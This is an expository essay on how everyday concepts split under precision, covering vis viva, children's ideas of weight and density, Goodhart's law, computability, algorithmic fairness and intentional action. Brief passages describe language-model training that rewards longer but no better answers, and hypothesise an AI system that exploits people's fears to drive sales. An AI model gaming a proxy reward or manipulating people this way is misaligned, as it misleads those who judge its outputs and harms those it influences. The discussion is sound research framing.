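Leibniz argued that raising 1 kilogram by 4 metres takes as much work as raising 4 kilograms by 1 metre, since the larger load can go up one kilogram at a time. Galileo had found that the speed of a falling body grows with the square root of the height, so if both bodies fall back down, the light one lands twice as fast as the heavy one. If their speeds are 2 and 1 in suitable units, mv is 2 for the light body and 4 for the heavy one, but mv² is 4 for both. Leibniz added that Descartes's measure, mv, would allow perpetual motion. If the heavy body could pass all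 its mv to the light one, the light one would move at speed 4, fast enough to climb 16 metres, although the work that raised the heavy body could have raised the light one only 4 metres.

Willem 's Gravesande, a Dutch follower of Newton who had favoured mv, tested the question around 1722 by dropping balls of the same size but different masses into soft clay. The balls made equal dents when their heights were inversely proportional to their masses, so a ball with a quarter of the mass had to fall from four times the height. Such balls have equal mv² but unequal mv when they land, and 's Gravesande accepted Leibniz's view.

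This did not persuade defenders of mv, who said that Leibniz's side was ignoring time. The table shows why their objection had some merit. It gives the time and distance in which a steady resistance of 1 newton would stop each of three moving bodies.

| Body | mv | mv² | Time to stop | Distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg at 1 m/s | 2 | 2 | 2 s | 1 m |
| 1 kg at 2 m/s | 2 | 4 | 2 s | 2 m |
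| 4 kg at 1 m/s | 4 | 4 | 4 s | 2 m |

If a steady force F stops a body in time t and distance d, then Ft = mv and Fd = ½mv². For a given force, the stopping time is therefore proportional to mv and the stopping distance to mv². The last two bodies go equally deep, like a pair of 's Gravesande's balls, but the heavier one takes twice as long to stop. The depth of a dent in clay depends on stopping distance, so the experiment was bound to support Leibniz's measure, mv², while timing the impact with a fast enough clock would have supported Descartes's, mv.

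### Was it only a dispute about words?

In his *Treatise on Dynamics* (1743), the French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert observed that if a body can compress one spring before it stops, the same body moving twice as fast can compress four. Measuring force by the number of obstacles a body overcomes therefore gives mv², while adding up the resistance moment by moment gives mv. Supporters of the two measures agreed about what the body would do in every case, so d'Alembert thought they disagreed only about the meaning of "force".

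He was right that no experiment could show which quantity deserved the name. But Descartes had also made a factual claim, that the total of mv never changes, and it is false. Suppose a 1-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres per second hits a 2-kilogram ball at rest, and both are perfectly springy. The light ball bounces back at 1 metre per second and the heavy one moves off at 2. Descartes's total rises from 3 to 1 + 4 = 5. If backward motion counts as negative, the total stays at 3, because −1 + 4 = 3. This corrected quantity is momentum. The total of mv² is also unchanged, at 9 before the collision and 1 + 8 = 9 after.

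Huygens had published both results in 1669, before Leibniz entered the argument. Neither law can replace the other. The momentum law alone would allow the two balls to stick together and move off at 1 metre per second, since 3 × 1 is also 3, but the second law rules this out for springy balls. D'Alembert derived the second law in the same book. It was fair to call the question of what "force" should mean verbal, but calling the whole dispute verbal hid the discovery that mechanics needs both quantities.

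Balls of soft clay do stick together, and mv² then falls from 9 to 3. Leibniz suggested that the missing force passes into the small parts of the bodies. In 1783, Lavoisier and Laplace discussed the hypothesis that heat is the *vis viva* of a body's invisible moving particles, as Fenby describes. Physicists eventually adopted a version of this idea, with ½mv², or kinetic energy, in place of mv². Because motion can turn into heat, they also replaced the conservation of heat, which Black had relied on, with the conservation of energy. In 's Gravesande's experiment, a 1-kilogram ball falling 4 metres would have warmed a kilogram of clay by only a few hundredths of a degree, so he had little chance of noticing that the motion had become heat.

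Better instruments alone did not divide either concept. The Florentines had thermometers a century before Black, and Boerhaave took their equal readings as proof of equal heat. He was right that gold and feathers in the same room share something, but they share temperature. Black made progress by using a thermometer in mixtures of two liquids and in melting ice, where heat and temperature diverge. The clay did the same for momentum and kinetic energy, though it recorded only kinetic energy, and each side was still right about the quantity it had in mind. Two people who disagree about whether a truthful but frightening advertisement is manipulative may be in a similar position, with one judging by deception and the other by the use of a weakness. To show that they are, someone would have to find effects that depend on one property and not the other, as stopping time depends on momentum and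 stopping distance on kinetic energy.

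## Why do everyday words lump quantities together, and when does that stop working?

Most steel objects a child picks up are heavy, and most polystyrene ones are light. "Steel is heavy" could mean that steel objects weigh a lot or that steel is dense, weighing a lot for its size, but a child rarely needs to know which. Smith and colleagues suggest that everyday experience alone may not teach children the difference.

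The same explanation probably applies to many everyday words. When two quantities vary together in familiar cases, people can predict nearly as well with one word as with two, and one word is easier to learn. Suppose two quantities are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.9, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Someone who ranks two random cases by one quantity will also rank them correctly by the other about 86% of the time. A second word would help only with the remaining 14%, many of which are near ties.

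But covariation can't be the whole explanation. Bigger things also tend to be heavier, yet English has separate words for size and weight, and very young children can tell the two apart.

### Weight and density in children

Smith and colleagues tested whether 78 children aged 3 to 9 confused size with weight. Their cubes included small, heavy ones of brass and steel and large, light ones of polystyrene and balsa wood. Each child predicted whether a cube would fit into a box and whether it would flatten a foam-rubber bridge. The children made only 11 mistakes in 624 predictions about the box. They made more mistakes about the bridge, but not because size misled them. Their error rate on the bridge task was 10% for cubes whose size was a bad guide to their weight and 14% for the rest.

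Density was much harder. The researchers wrapped ten blocks of steel and aluminium in yellow paper and asked each child to sort them into a "steel family" and an "aluminium family". The children had already practised on pairs of equal size, in which the steel block was always heavier. In the sorting task, the two smallest steel blocks weighed 72 and 148 grams, while the two largest aluminium blocks weighed 263 and 300, so a child who sorted by weight alone would misplace at least some of these four. In another task, children held a small steel block and a heavier aluminium one and said which was steel. In a third, they judged which of two unwrapped cylinders was made of "a heavier kind of stuff". The table combines the results of the three tasks.

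| Age | Weight only, or no clear pattern | Weight and density mixed | Density distinct from weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 6–7 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 8–9 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

Children in the middle column judged some objects by weight and others by weight for size, depending partly on what they had just handled. When they sorted a misleading block correctly, they had held a block of similar size but different metal 1.8 blocks earlier on average, compared with 3.1 when they sorted it incorrectly. Smith and colleagues conclude that most children aged 5 to 7 have a single concept that includes both weight and density, much like the Florentines' single concept of heat.

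Children merge weight with density but not with size, perhaps because people can see size and feel weight but can't sense density directly. Smith and colleagues add that "heavy" always involves a comparison. A telephone can be heavy for a telephone, or heavy for a child to lift, so "heavy for its size" seems like another comparison of the same sort. People may therefore be most likely to lump two quantities together when they covary and are hard to observe separately.

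The older children also thought of weight differently. In interviews with some of the same children, three-quarters of those aged 4 to 6 said a piece of polystyrene weighs nothing, often because it didn't feel as if it weighed anything. Three-quarters of the 8- and 9-year-olds said it weighs a tiny bit, because everything has to weigh something. Once children think of weight as a property of all matter, even in tiny pieces, they can compare materials by how much the same amount of each weighs.

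### One concept or many small pieces?

In *Toward an Epistemology of Physics* (1993), the education researcher Andrea diSessa describes untaught physics as a large, loose collection of small ideas, such as that more effort produces a greater result or that motion dies away by itself. Different situations prompt different ideas, and the ideas need not form a theory. On this view, a child who judges by weight in one task and by density in the next may not have a merged concept of the two. Each answer may come from a separate idea that the task prompted, in which case the single concept is partly an artefact of how researchers group the answers.

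Kloos and colleagues (2010) argue that children and adults confuse density with heaviness because of competing constraints in the task at hand, rather than because of a standing belief. There is also evidence that young children have some grasp of density. Kloos and Somerville (2001) cite a 1993 study by Kohn, who found that preschoolers understand the link between an object's density and whether it floats.

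Kohn's finding is a problem for Smith and colleagues because, by their own criterion, a child who reliably used density to predict whether an object would float and weight to predict whether a bridge would collapse would not have a single merged concept. But diSessa's view does not by itself explain why children start to separate weight from density at about the age when they change their ideas about matter. Seventy-eight children, each tested at only one age, are too few to settle the question.

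The same doubt applies to adults and "manipulation". Someone who calls one advertisement manipulative because it is deceptive and another manipulative because it exploits fear may have one loose concept or two separate reactions with the same name. Their use of the word alone would not show which.

### What keeps the quantities together

The philosopher Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds helps to explain when lumping works. *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (Boyd, 1991) describes a *homeostatic property cluster* as a group of properties that often occur together because some mechanism causes them to. Boyd's main example is biological species. Members of a species resemble one another in anatomy, physiology and behaviour, though never perfectly, and in sexually reproducing species, interbreeding helps to maintain the resemblance. When one population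 is splitting into two, some of the mechanisms may have stopped working, and there may be no correct answer about which species an intermediate animal belongs to. Boyd thinks a sharper definition would be a mistake here because it would hide how species evolve.

In *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters*, De Canson (2026) applies the idea to medicine. A disease's symptoms, response to treatment and likely course tend to go together because the same underlying process in the body produces them.

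Boyd was writing about kinds of thing, but similar reasoning applies to the quantities lumped together as "weight". Mass and gravitational force varied together for merchants because the merchants all lived on the surface of one planet. Steel objects are usually heavy because people make steel into pans and hammers, but a steel sewing needle is light. Knowing the mechanism is more useful than knowing the correlation because it helps to predict where the word will fail, such as on the Moon, which even a correlation of 0.99 among merchants' sacks would not reveal.

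Two objections complicate this account. Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that convention plays some part in deciding which mechanisms define a kind, so even experts who know all the facts might divide a cluster differently. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi denies that a mechanism always keeps the properties together. Without a mechanism, people can rely only on past correlations and have less warning of when those will end.

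### Four causes of decoupling

Covarying quantities can come apart, or turn out to have been apart already, for at least four reasons:

- *New environments.* People go somewhere that the mechanism does not operate, as astronauts do when they leave the Earth.
- *New instruments.* Someone measures a difference that was always there but was too small to notice. Richer's discovery in Cayenne needed both a new environment and a clock good enough to register it.
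- *Extreme values.* A difference that hardly matters in ordinary cases becomes large in unusual ones.
- *Deliberate optimization.* Someone pushes one quantity as high as possible and pays no attention to the other.

To see the effect of extreme values, suppose X and Y are normally distributed quantities, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. If their correlation is r, then among cases where X = x, Y has an average of rx and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). For r = 0.9, that standard deviation is √0.19, or about 0.44, whatever the value of x.

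A case exactly 1 standard deviation above average on X has an expected Y of 0.9. Its Y must exceed that by only 0.1 to be above 1, and the chance of this is about 41%. A case at 5 on X has an expected Y of 4.5. To be above 5, its Y must exceed the expected value by 0.5. Y varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the chance falls to about 13%.

| X | Expected Y | Expected shortfall | Chance that Y is above X |
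|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 41% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 32% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 25% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 18% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 13% |

This is why the best case on one measure is rarely the best on another. Gregory Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, gives the example of tennis, where good players serve fast but the fastest servers on record were not the best players of their time. He also explains the effect with an imaginary world in which wealth depends equally on two independent traits, intelligence and conscientiousness. For every ten people at least 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, there are over 400 who are at least 3 above. About ten of those 400 are also at least 2 above average in conscientiousness, which makes them richer than someone who is 4 above average in intelligence and average in conscientiousness. The richest person is therefore likely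 to come from the larger group.

One reader of Lewis's essay pointed out that correlations weaken within any narrow range of X, whether at the extremes or in the middle. If the overall correlation is 0.9, it is about 0.65 among the top tenth of cases on X and only about 0.15 among the middle tenth. Two measures constantly rank middling cases differently, but the differences are tiny and nobody minds. The differences are larger at the top, where people also care more about who is best.

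The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, extends this to everyday concepts. He argues that happiness combines correlated properties such as positive emotions, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning. People agree about ordinary cases and disagree about extreme ones because they have different ideas of what the word covers.

A word can still be useful at extreme values. A case at 5 on X has an expected Y of 4.5, which is also extraordinarily high. Some quantities even become more closely correlated at the extremes. Another of Lewis's readers noted that shares in different industries move fairly independently in ordinary times but fall together in a crash.

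### Goodhart's law

Deliberate optimization can do more damage. In a 1975 remark about monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several ways this happens. An important difference is between selecting cases that already score well on a proxy (the measure that stands in for the real goal) and changing the scores directly. Suppose that pupils' test marks have a correlation of 0.9 with what they know. A school that admits pupils with marks 2 standard deviations above average will get pupils whose knowledge is, on average, 1.8 standard deviations above average.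 If a teacher instead adds 2 standard deviations to everyone's marks, nobody knows any more than before. The correlation was the same in both cases, but altering the marks breaks the causal link from knowledge to marks that produced it.

Interventions can also fail less obviously. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language model training, where a second model often scores the answers. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, the scoring model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, and training will then produce longer answers that are no better.

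How well selecting on a proxy works depends on the proxy's errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the error. If G and ξ are independent and normal, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers falls very slowly towards zero as selection gets stricter. If the overall correlation is 0.9, it is still about 0.54 among the top 1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this case "benign" because the expected value of the goal keeps rising even as the correlation disappears.

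The outcome is worse if very large discrepancies between the measure M and the goal G are much more common than in a normal distribution. A very high score is then more likely to reflect a huge error than a huge success. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that M and G can even become negatively correlated among the top scorers. They suggest that in such cases, with an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half can be counterproductive. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which large errors occur mostly where the goal is low, so stricter selection pushes the goal towards its minimum.

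All these calculations assume that the relationship between proxy and goal stays the same. Strong optimization can produce cases unlike any seen before, where the relationship is different. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolating beyond the data, and notes that it is harder to anticipate than ordinary error because the change can be sudden. Other people may also react to the measure. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

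### A prediction about manipulation

People learn the word "manipulation" mainly from cases of one person influencing another. Human influencers have limited knowledge, time and skill, which may help explain why the candidate components of manipulation occur together. Finding out what a stranger fears usually takes long acquaintance, and someone who is after the stranger's money has to hide that aim in the meantime. Inventing a lie is also quicker than finding true statements that would have the same effect on a particular person. So people who exploit a vulnerability may often hide their aims and lie as well.

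An AI system might not have the same limits. If it had a record of someone's past conversations, it could know their weaknesses without first winning their trust, and it could search for accurate but frightening messages as easily as it could make up a lie. Training could further separate deception from the exploitation of fears. If developers penalised false statements but still rewarded the system for sales, it might learn to deceive less but exploit fears just as much, or even more.

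The covariation explanation therefore predicts that the components will be less strongly correlated in AI systems' attempts at influence than in human ones, and that people will disagree more about which of the AI systems' attempts to call manipulative. To test this, researchers could collect comparable attempts by people and by AI systems and have a separate group of raters judge each component, because a rater who already thinks an attempt is manipulative may score it high on everything. The two collections would also need to cover a similar range, since a collection of only the most deceptive attempts would show weak correlations even if the components were still strongly correlated across the full range.

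The prediction could fail if the components never covaried closely. The organisers of a surprise party deceive the guest of honour and hide their purpose, but they don't exploit anyone. English also has ordinary words for lying, secrecy and taking advantage, so people may already distinguish these as easily as children distinguish size from weight. The prediction could also fail if the components occur together for some reason other than human limits. If people combine them to get others to do things they would refuse on reflection, an AI system with the same aim might combine them too, however much it knows.

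## Does every everyday term split when it is made precise?

Some terms do not split when people make them precise. The best-known example is "effectively calculable", which logicians defined in the 1930s. A method of calculation is effective if a person with only paper and pencil could finish it in a finite number of steps by following exact instructions that require no insight. Long multiplication is an effective method.

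People had used such methods for centuries without a definition, because anyone who claims that a method exists can produce it. Logicians needed a definition when they began to suspect that some problems have no effective method, since a proof of that must rule out every possible method. In particular, they wanted to know whether any method could decide which formulas of a basic system of logic are provable.

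### Three definitions of "calculable"

Logicians proposed three definitions that look very different. Each can be illustrated with 2 + 3:

- *Turing machines.* The English mathematician Alan Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of rules. It could start with two strokes, a blank and three strokes, then fill in the blank and erase the last stroke, leaving five.
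- *The lambda calculus.* In this notation, which the American logician Alonzo Church devised, all calculation consists of substituting one expression for another. The number 2 stands for doing something twice and 3 for doing it three times, so their sum stands for doing it twice and then three times more.
- *Recursive functions.* Several logicians, including Kurt Gödel, built complicated functions out of very simple ones. Two equations are enough for addition: x + 0 = x, and x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1. Applying the second equation three times and then the first reduces 2 + 3 to 2 + 1 + 1 + 1.

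Church and his student Stephen Kleene proved that the lambda calculus and the recursive functions cover the same functions of whole numbers. Turing then proved that his machines cover the same ones (*The Church-Turing Thesis*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1997). The claim that these are all the effectively calculable functions is now called the Church-Turing thesis. In 1936 Church and Turing each used it to show that no effective method can decide which formulas are provable.

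Gödel thought this agreement unusual because most concepts in logic depend on the choice of a formal system. For example, a statement that is unprovable in one system may be provable in a stronger one. But Gödel noticed in 1936 that moving to a stronger system of the kind he was studying adds no new calculable functions. The encyclopedia article *Church Turing thesis* reports his remark that there was something "absolute" about the concept.

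If "effectively calculable" had covered two concepts, definitions with such different starting points would probably have disagreed about some function. But agreement alone does not prove the definitions right, since all three could have left out the same functions. Gödel called Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory" and accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's version. Turing had started from what a human clerk does when calculating, which gave a reason to think nothing was missing. The logician Emil Post still objected to treating the thesis as a definition, which he said "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

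"Effectively calculable" also had an advantage over most everyday terms, including "manipulation", because logicians already used "effective" in a technical sense and largely agreed about which methods it covered.

The three definitions settle which functions people can calculate, but not what an algorithm is. Someone can add 40 to 60 by counting up one at a time or by adding column by column. Both procedures calculate the same function, yet few people would call them the same algorithm.

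The definitions also don't determine what people can compute in a reasonable time. A truth table tests whether a logical formula is true in every possible case, and each extra variable doubles its number of rows. With 10 variables it has 1,024 rows, but with 100 it has about 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years. Even Turing machines can differ in speed. A machine with one tape needs on the order of n² steps to check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards, while a machine with two tapes needs only on the order of n. A term can therefore have a single definition for one purpose but need more for others.

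### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Fairness in risk prediction is the closest precedent for "manipulation", because "fair" is a moral word that researchers have tried to define exactly. The modern debate began with COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same proportion of those labelled high-risk in each group went on to reoffend.

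Both sides had their figures right, but they were using different measures:

- *Predictive value* is the proportion of people with a high-risk label who reoffend.
- The *false-positive rate* is the proportion of people who do not reoffend but receive a high-risk label anyway.
- The *miss rate* is the proportion of people who reoffend but do not receive the label.

The two groups also had different *base rates*, meaning the proportion of each group that reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives these as 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the Florida data that ProPublica used. She shows that the four quantities obey an equation. If p is the base rate, V the predictive value and M the miss rate, then

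false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − V)/V × (1 − M).

If two groups have the same V and M but different p, their false-positive rates must differ unless the label is perfectly accurate. The table shows this for two groups of 1,000 people, each with a predictive value of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 25% |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
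| Of these, labelled high risk | 400 | 200 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 100 | 50 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are three times as likely to be labelled high risk as those in group B. A court could raise group B's false-positive rate to 20% by labelling another 100 of its members who will not reoffend as high risk. But then only 200 of the 350 people labelled high risk in group B would reoffend, so the label's predictive value for that group would fall to 57%.

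Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar theorem about risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They consider three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that 70% of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend also have the same average score in both groups. They observe that all three seem to be versions of one goal, that scores should work equally well for everyone. Yet a score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate, and it can come close to meeting them only if one of these is nearly true.

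Physicists who separated mass from gravitational force could use both, each in its own calculations, but a court that uses an imperfect label cannot equalise both predictive value and error rates across groups when base rates differ. Separating these two meanings of "fair" explained why ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed, but it did not settle which one the court should use.

### Fairness since the theorem

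*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a numerical example of the trade-off, using two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. When everyone with a score above 0.5 counts as high risk, the groups' false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.3 makes the error rates nearly equal, but that group's predictive value falls from 68.5% to about 54%, and a score of 0.4 then counts as high risk only in the second group.

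The conflict also comes in degrees. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) study scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole. They show that the weighted violations of the three conditions add up to the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the outcome falls on the groups. Group A in the table makes up 67% of the people who reoffend and 40% of those who do not, so this measure is 0.27. Halving the mean squared error would halve the total, so developers can reduce the conflict without choosing among the conditions. A small total does not prove fairness, however, because violations in opposite directions cancel out. Elzayn and Goldin also find that the conflict can disappear when the outcome is a quantity, such as income, rather than a yes or no.

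Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a predictor as fair. If the data for two groups differ at all, a predictor can pass every test on the list and still fail another, even when base rates are equal. They also point out that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s found similar conflicts between definitions of a fair educational or employment test. But in their proof, they count any statistical difference between groups as a possible kind of unfairness, and some philosophers think that many such differences have nothing to do with fairness.

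*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, by the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), supports this view with a thought experiment. Everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and a lottery sends each person to room A or room B. An algorithm reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half. Room A has twelve coins labelled 0.75 and eight labelled 0.125, while room B has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at the labelled rates, ten people in each room get heads. The predictive value is 75% in room A and 60% in room B, and the false-positive rates are 30% and 40%. Nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room, so Hedden concludes that fairness requires neither equal predictive value nor equal error rates. He considers eleven criteria and rejects all but calibration. If he is right, the theorems do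 not show that the requirements of fairness conflict.

Critics have since questioned calibration too. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, disputes its defenders' claim that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone, because each person belongs to many groups. A score could be calibrated for men and for women but not for young men, and only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group. Other philosophers doubt that the example of lotteries and coins applies to race, because it leaves out history.

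Researchers have not settled on one definition of fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes philosophers who want scores to be equally good evidence about everyone from those who want institutions to take equal care over errors. Both groups can appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike because they disagree about which cases are alike. The entry says this literature has "a hole at its very center", since many authors never explain what they think fairness requires. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a survey, concludes that practitioners must choose between the criteria based on context.

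*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan 2025) argues that researchers have been assessing the wrong thing. Even if the risk-assessment tool COMPAS had shown no racial disparity, people could still ask whether it is just to jail someone for a crime they have not committed. Narayanan would use fairness measures only as warning signs that something may be wrong with the whole institution, never as constraints for an algorithm to satisfy.

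Measures of fairness are hard to apply in practice, as Amsterdam found when it tried to build a fair algorithm for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025), officials revised the algorithm after tests revealed bias, but some biases, including one against women, remained in a live pilot, and the city scrapped it. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which investigated the project, notes that the same model can count as fair or unfair depending on the measure.

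Exact definitions of manipulation might likewise clarify a disagreement without ending it. But nobody has proved a similar theorem about manipulation, and openly giving people honest and relevant reasons avoids all four of its candidate components at once. In particular cases, avoiding one component could still lead to another. For example, a doctor who tells an anxious patient every risk of an operation avoids deception but may frighten the patient into refusing it.

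### Is "intentionally" one concept?

A term can also look divided when it is not. Early philosophers thought people do something intentionally if they want an outcome and believe their action will bring it about. Later theorists found counterexamples and added requirements to this definition, first an intention to act, then skill, and then awareness of what one is doing.

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe found a case that even these five conditions cannot explain. A company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and starts the programme. Most people say he harmed the environment intentionally. If the programme will instead help the environment and he is just as indifferent, most people say he did not help it intentionally.

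Some researchers concluded that "intentionally" has several meanings. Nichols and Ulatowski suggested in 2007 that it sometimes means that a person had a motive for doing something and sometimes that they knew it would happen. The chairman knew about the harm but had no motive to cause it, so whether he caused it intentionally depends on which meaning is used. But he also knew about the help, so this theory needs a further explanation of why people judge the two cases differently.

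Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, argue that "intentionally" expresses only one concept. On their account, a person did something intentionally to the extent that it happened because of the person's attitude towards it, and the attitude had its effect in the usual way, through a decision. The definition is short, but it depends on how people judge causes, which is complicated. People say that lightning caused a forest fire and rarely mention oxygen, although the fire needed both. Quillien and German explain this by proposing that people imagine other ways things could have gone and look for the factor that varies with the outcome. People more readily imagine things being normal, or others behaving as they should.

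This explains how people judge the chairman. They expect him to care about the environment, and when they imagine that he does, they imagine him rejecting the harmful programme. His indifference therefore seems to have caused the harm. A chairman who cared would still have started the helpful programme, so his indifference seems to make no difference there.

The same account covers a different puzzle. Jake, a poor marksman, aims at a bull's-eye, his hand slips, and the shot goes wild but hits the target. In one of Knobe's studies, 28% of people said he hit it intentionally, compared with 79% when he was an expert who made a perfect shot. Jake's wish to hit the target would usually have led to a miss, so people attributed his success to luck.

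Quillien and German tested the account in six studies. In one, 195 people read 19 sentences about a woman called Anne, such as "Anne was sweating" and "Anne stole a pound of peaches". Half rated how intentional each event was, and half rated how much it depended on whether she wanted it to happen. The two sets of ratings matched closely, but this is only modest support, since theories that posit several concepts would also predict that people sweat unintentionally and steal on purpose. A later study provides stronger support. It varied how unusual events were and how they combined to produce an outcome, and people's judgements changed in a way that only the causal account had predicted.

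The single-concept account explains more cases than the theory of two meanings does, but it has not settled the dispute. Some psychologists think that people call the harm intentional because they want to blame the chairman. Blame could affect judgements about causes as well, so finding the same pattern in judgements about intention and causes does not rule this out. The single-concept account also does not easily explain why luck makes much less difference to whether people call a lucky shot intentional when the shooter has an immoral aim.

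### Signs of one concept or several

Agreement between separate definitions is evidence that they describe one concept, and the evidence is stronger when the definitions are more independent and cover more cases. Turing and Church started from different ideas, and their definitions of computability provably agree on every function of whole numbers. If philosophers had adjusted two definitions of manipulation to fit the same dozen examples, agreement on those examples would be weak evidence.

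If a term is merely vague, people disagree mainly about borderline cases, and small changes of wording may change their answers. Disagreements are more systematic when the term covers distinct properties. With predictive value and miss rate fixed as in the table, and group A's base rate at 50%, group B's false-positive rate is 13.3% if its base rate is 40%, 6.7% if it is 25%, and 2.2% if it is 10%. The gap between the groups grows predictably as their base rates move apart. This pattern shows that the measures capture different properties, but, as Hedden's coins suggest, it does not show that fairness requires either of them.

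A long list of conditions for applying a term is weak evidence that the term covers several concepts, because one simple model may explain why each condition usually matters. To support a single concept, that model has to predict puzzling judgements that were not used to build it better than a model with several concepts does. Researchers could fit both kinds of model to the same judgements about manipulation, then compare their predictions for new cases, including surprise parties and truthful but frightening advertisements.

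## What happens to the old word after a split?

Before Newton, people were often right when they said that one sack of grain was heavier than another, although nobody had yet distinguished mass from gravitational force. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, the philosopher Hartry Field considers whether "heavier" stood for mass or force. It must have stood for something, or people could never have been right about the sacks. But their use of the word fits mass and force about equally well, and no third quantity fits it better. Field concludes that "heavier" sort of stood for both and did not definitely stand for either.

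On this view, only some comparisons had a definite answer before the split. Gravity pulls on a 10-kilogram stone on the Moon with a force of 16 newtons, and on a 1-kilogram stone on Earth with 9.8. The stone on the Moon has more mass and is pulled harder, so it is heavier in the old sense. A 3-kilogram stone on the Moon also has more mass than the one on Earth, but gravity pulls on it with only 4.8 newtons. There is no fact about whether that stone is heavier in the old sense, so studying how people spoke in 1600 would not settle the question.

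### What did Newton's "mass" refer to?

Field had made a similar argument in 1973 about Newton's word "mass". Einstein's special theory of relativity (1905) contains two quantities that resemble Newton's mass. A body's *rest mass*, m, is the same however fast the body moves. Its *relativistic mass* is γm, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. At 0.6 of the speed of light, γ = 1/√0.64 = 1.25, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. At the speed of the Earth in its orbit, about 30 kilometres per second, the two masses differ by about five parts in a billion, which Newton had no way to detect.

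Some claims in Newton's physics are true of rest mass, some of relativistic mass and some of both.

| Claim | If "mass" means rest mass | If "mass" means relativistic mass |
|---|---|---|
| A body's mass does not depend on its speed | True | False |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True |
| Total mass stays the same in a collision | False | True |
| The greater a body's mass, the more force it takes to produce a given acceleration from a given speed | True | True |

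The third claim is the least obvious. Suppose two balls of clay, each with a rest mass of 1 kilogram and each moving at 0.6 times the speed of light, collide head-on and stick together in a motionless lump, and no energy escapes. The balls' relativistic masses add up to 2.5 kilograms, and the lump has that same relativistic mass. Because the lump is motionless, its rest mass equals its relativistic mass, so the total rest mass has risen from 2 kilograms to 2.5.

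Field concluded, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that Newtonian "mass" partially refers to both quantities, which he called *partial denotation*. A sentence is definitely true if it is true whichever quantity "mass" stands for. When Newton weighed an object on a balance and gave its mass as between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms, he said something definitely true. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is neither definitely true nor definitely false. "Mass" was not ambiguous in the way "bank" is, because each of Newton's uses partially denoted both quantities.

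The philosophers John Earman and Arthur Fine replied in 1977 that Newton had referred to rest mass all along. On this reading, he was right that mass does not depend on speed but wrong about momentum. They accepted that partial denotation was possible, but not that "mass" was an example of it. They need a reason to give Newton's belief about speed more importance than his belief about momentum, which is just as central to his mechanics.

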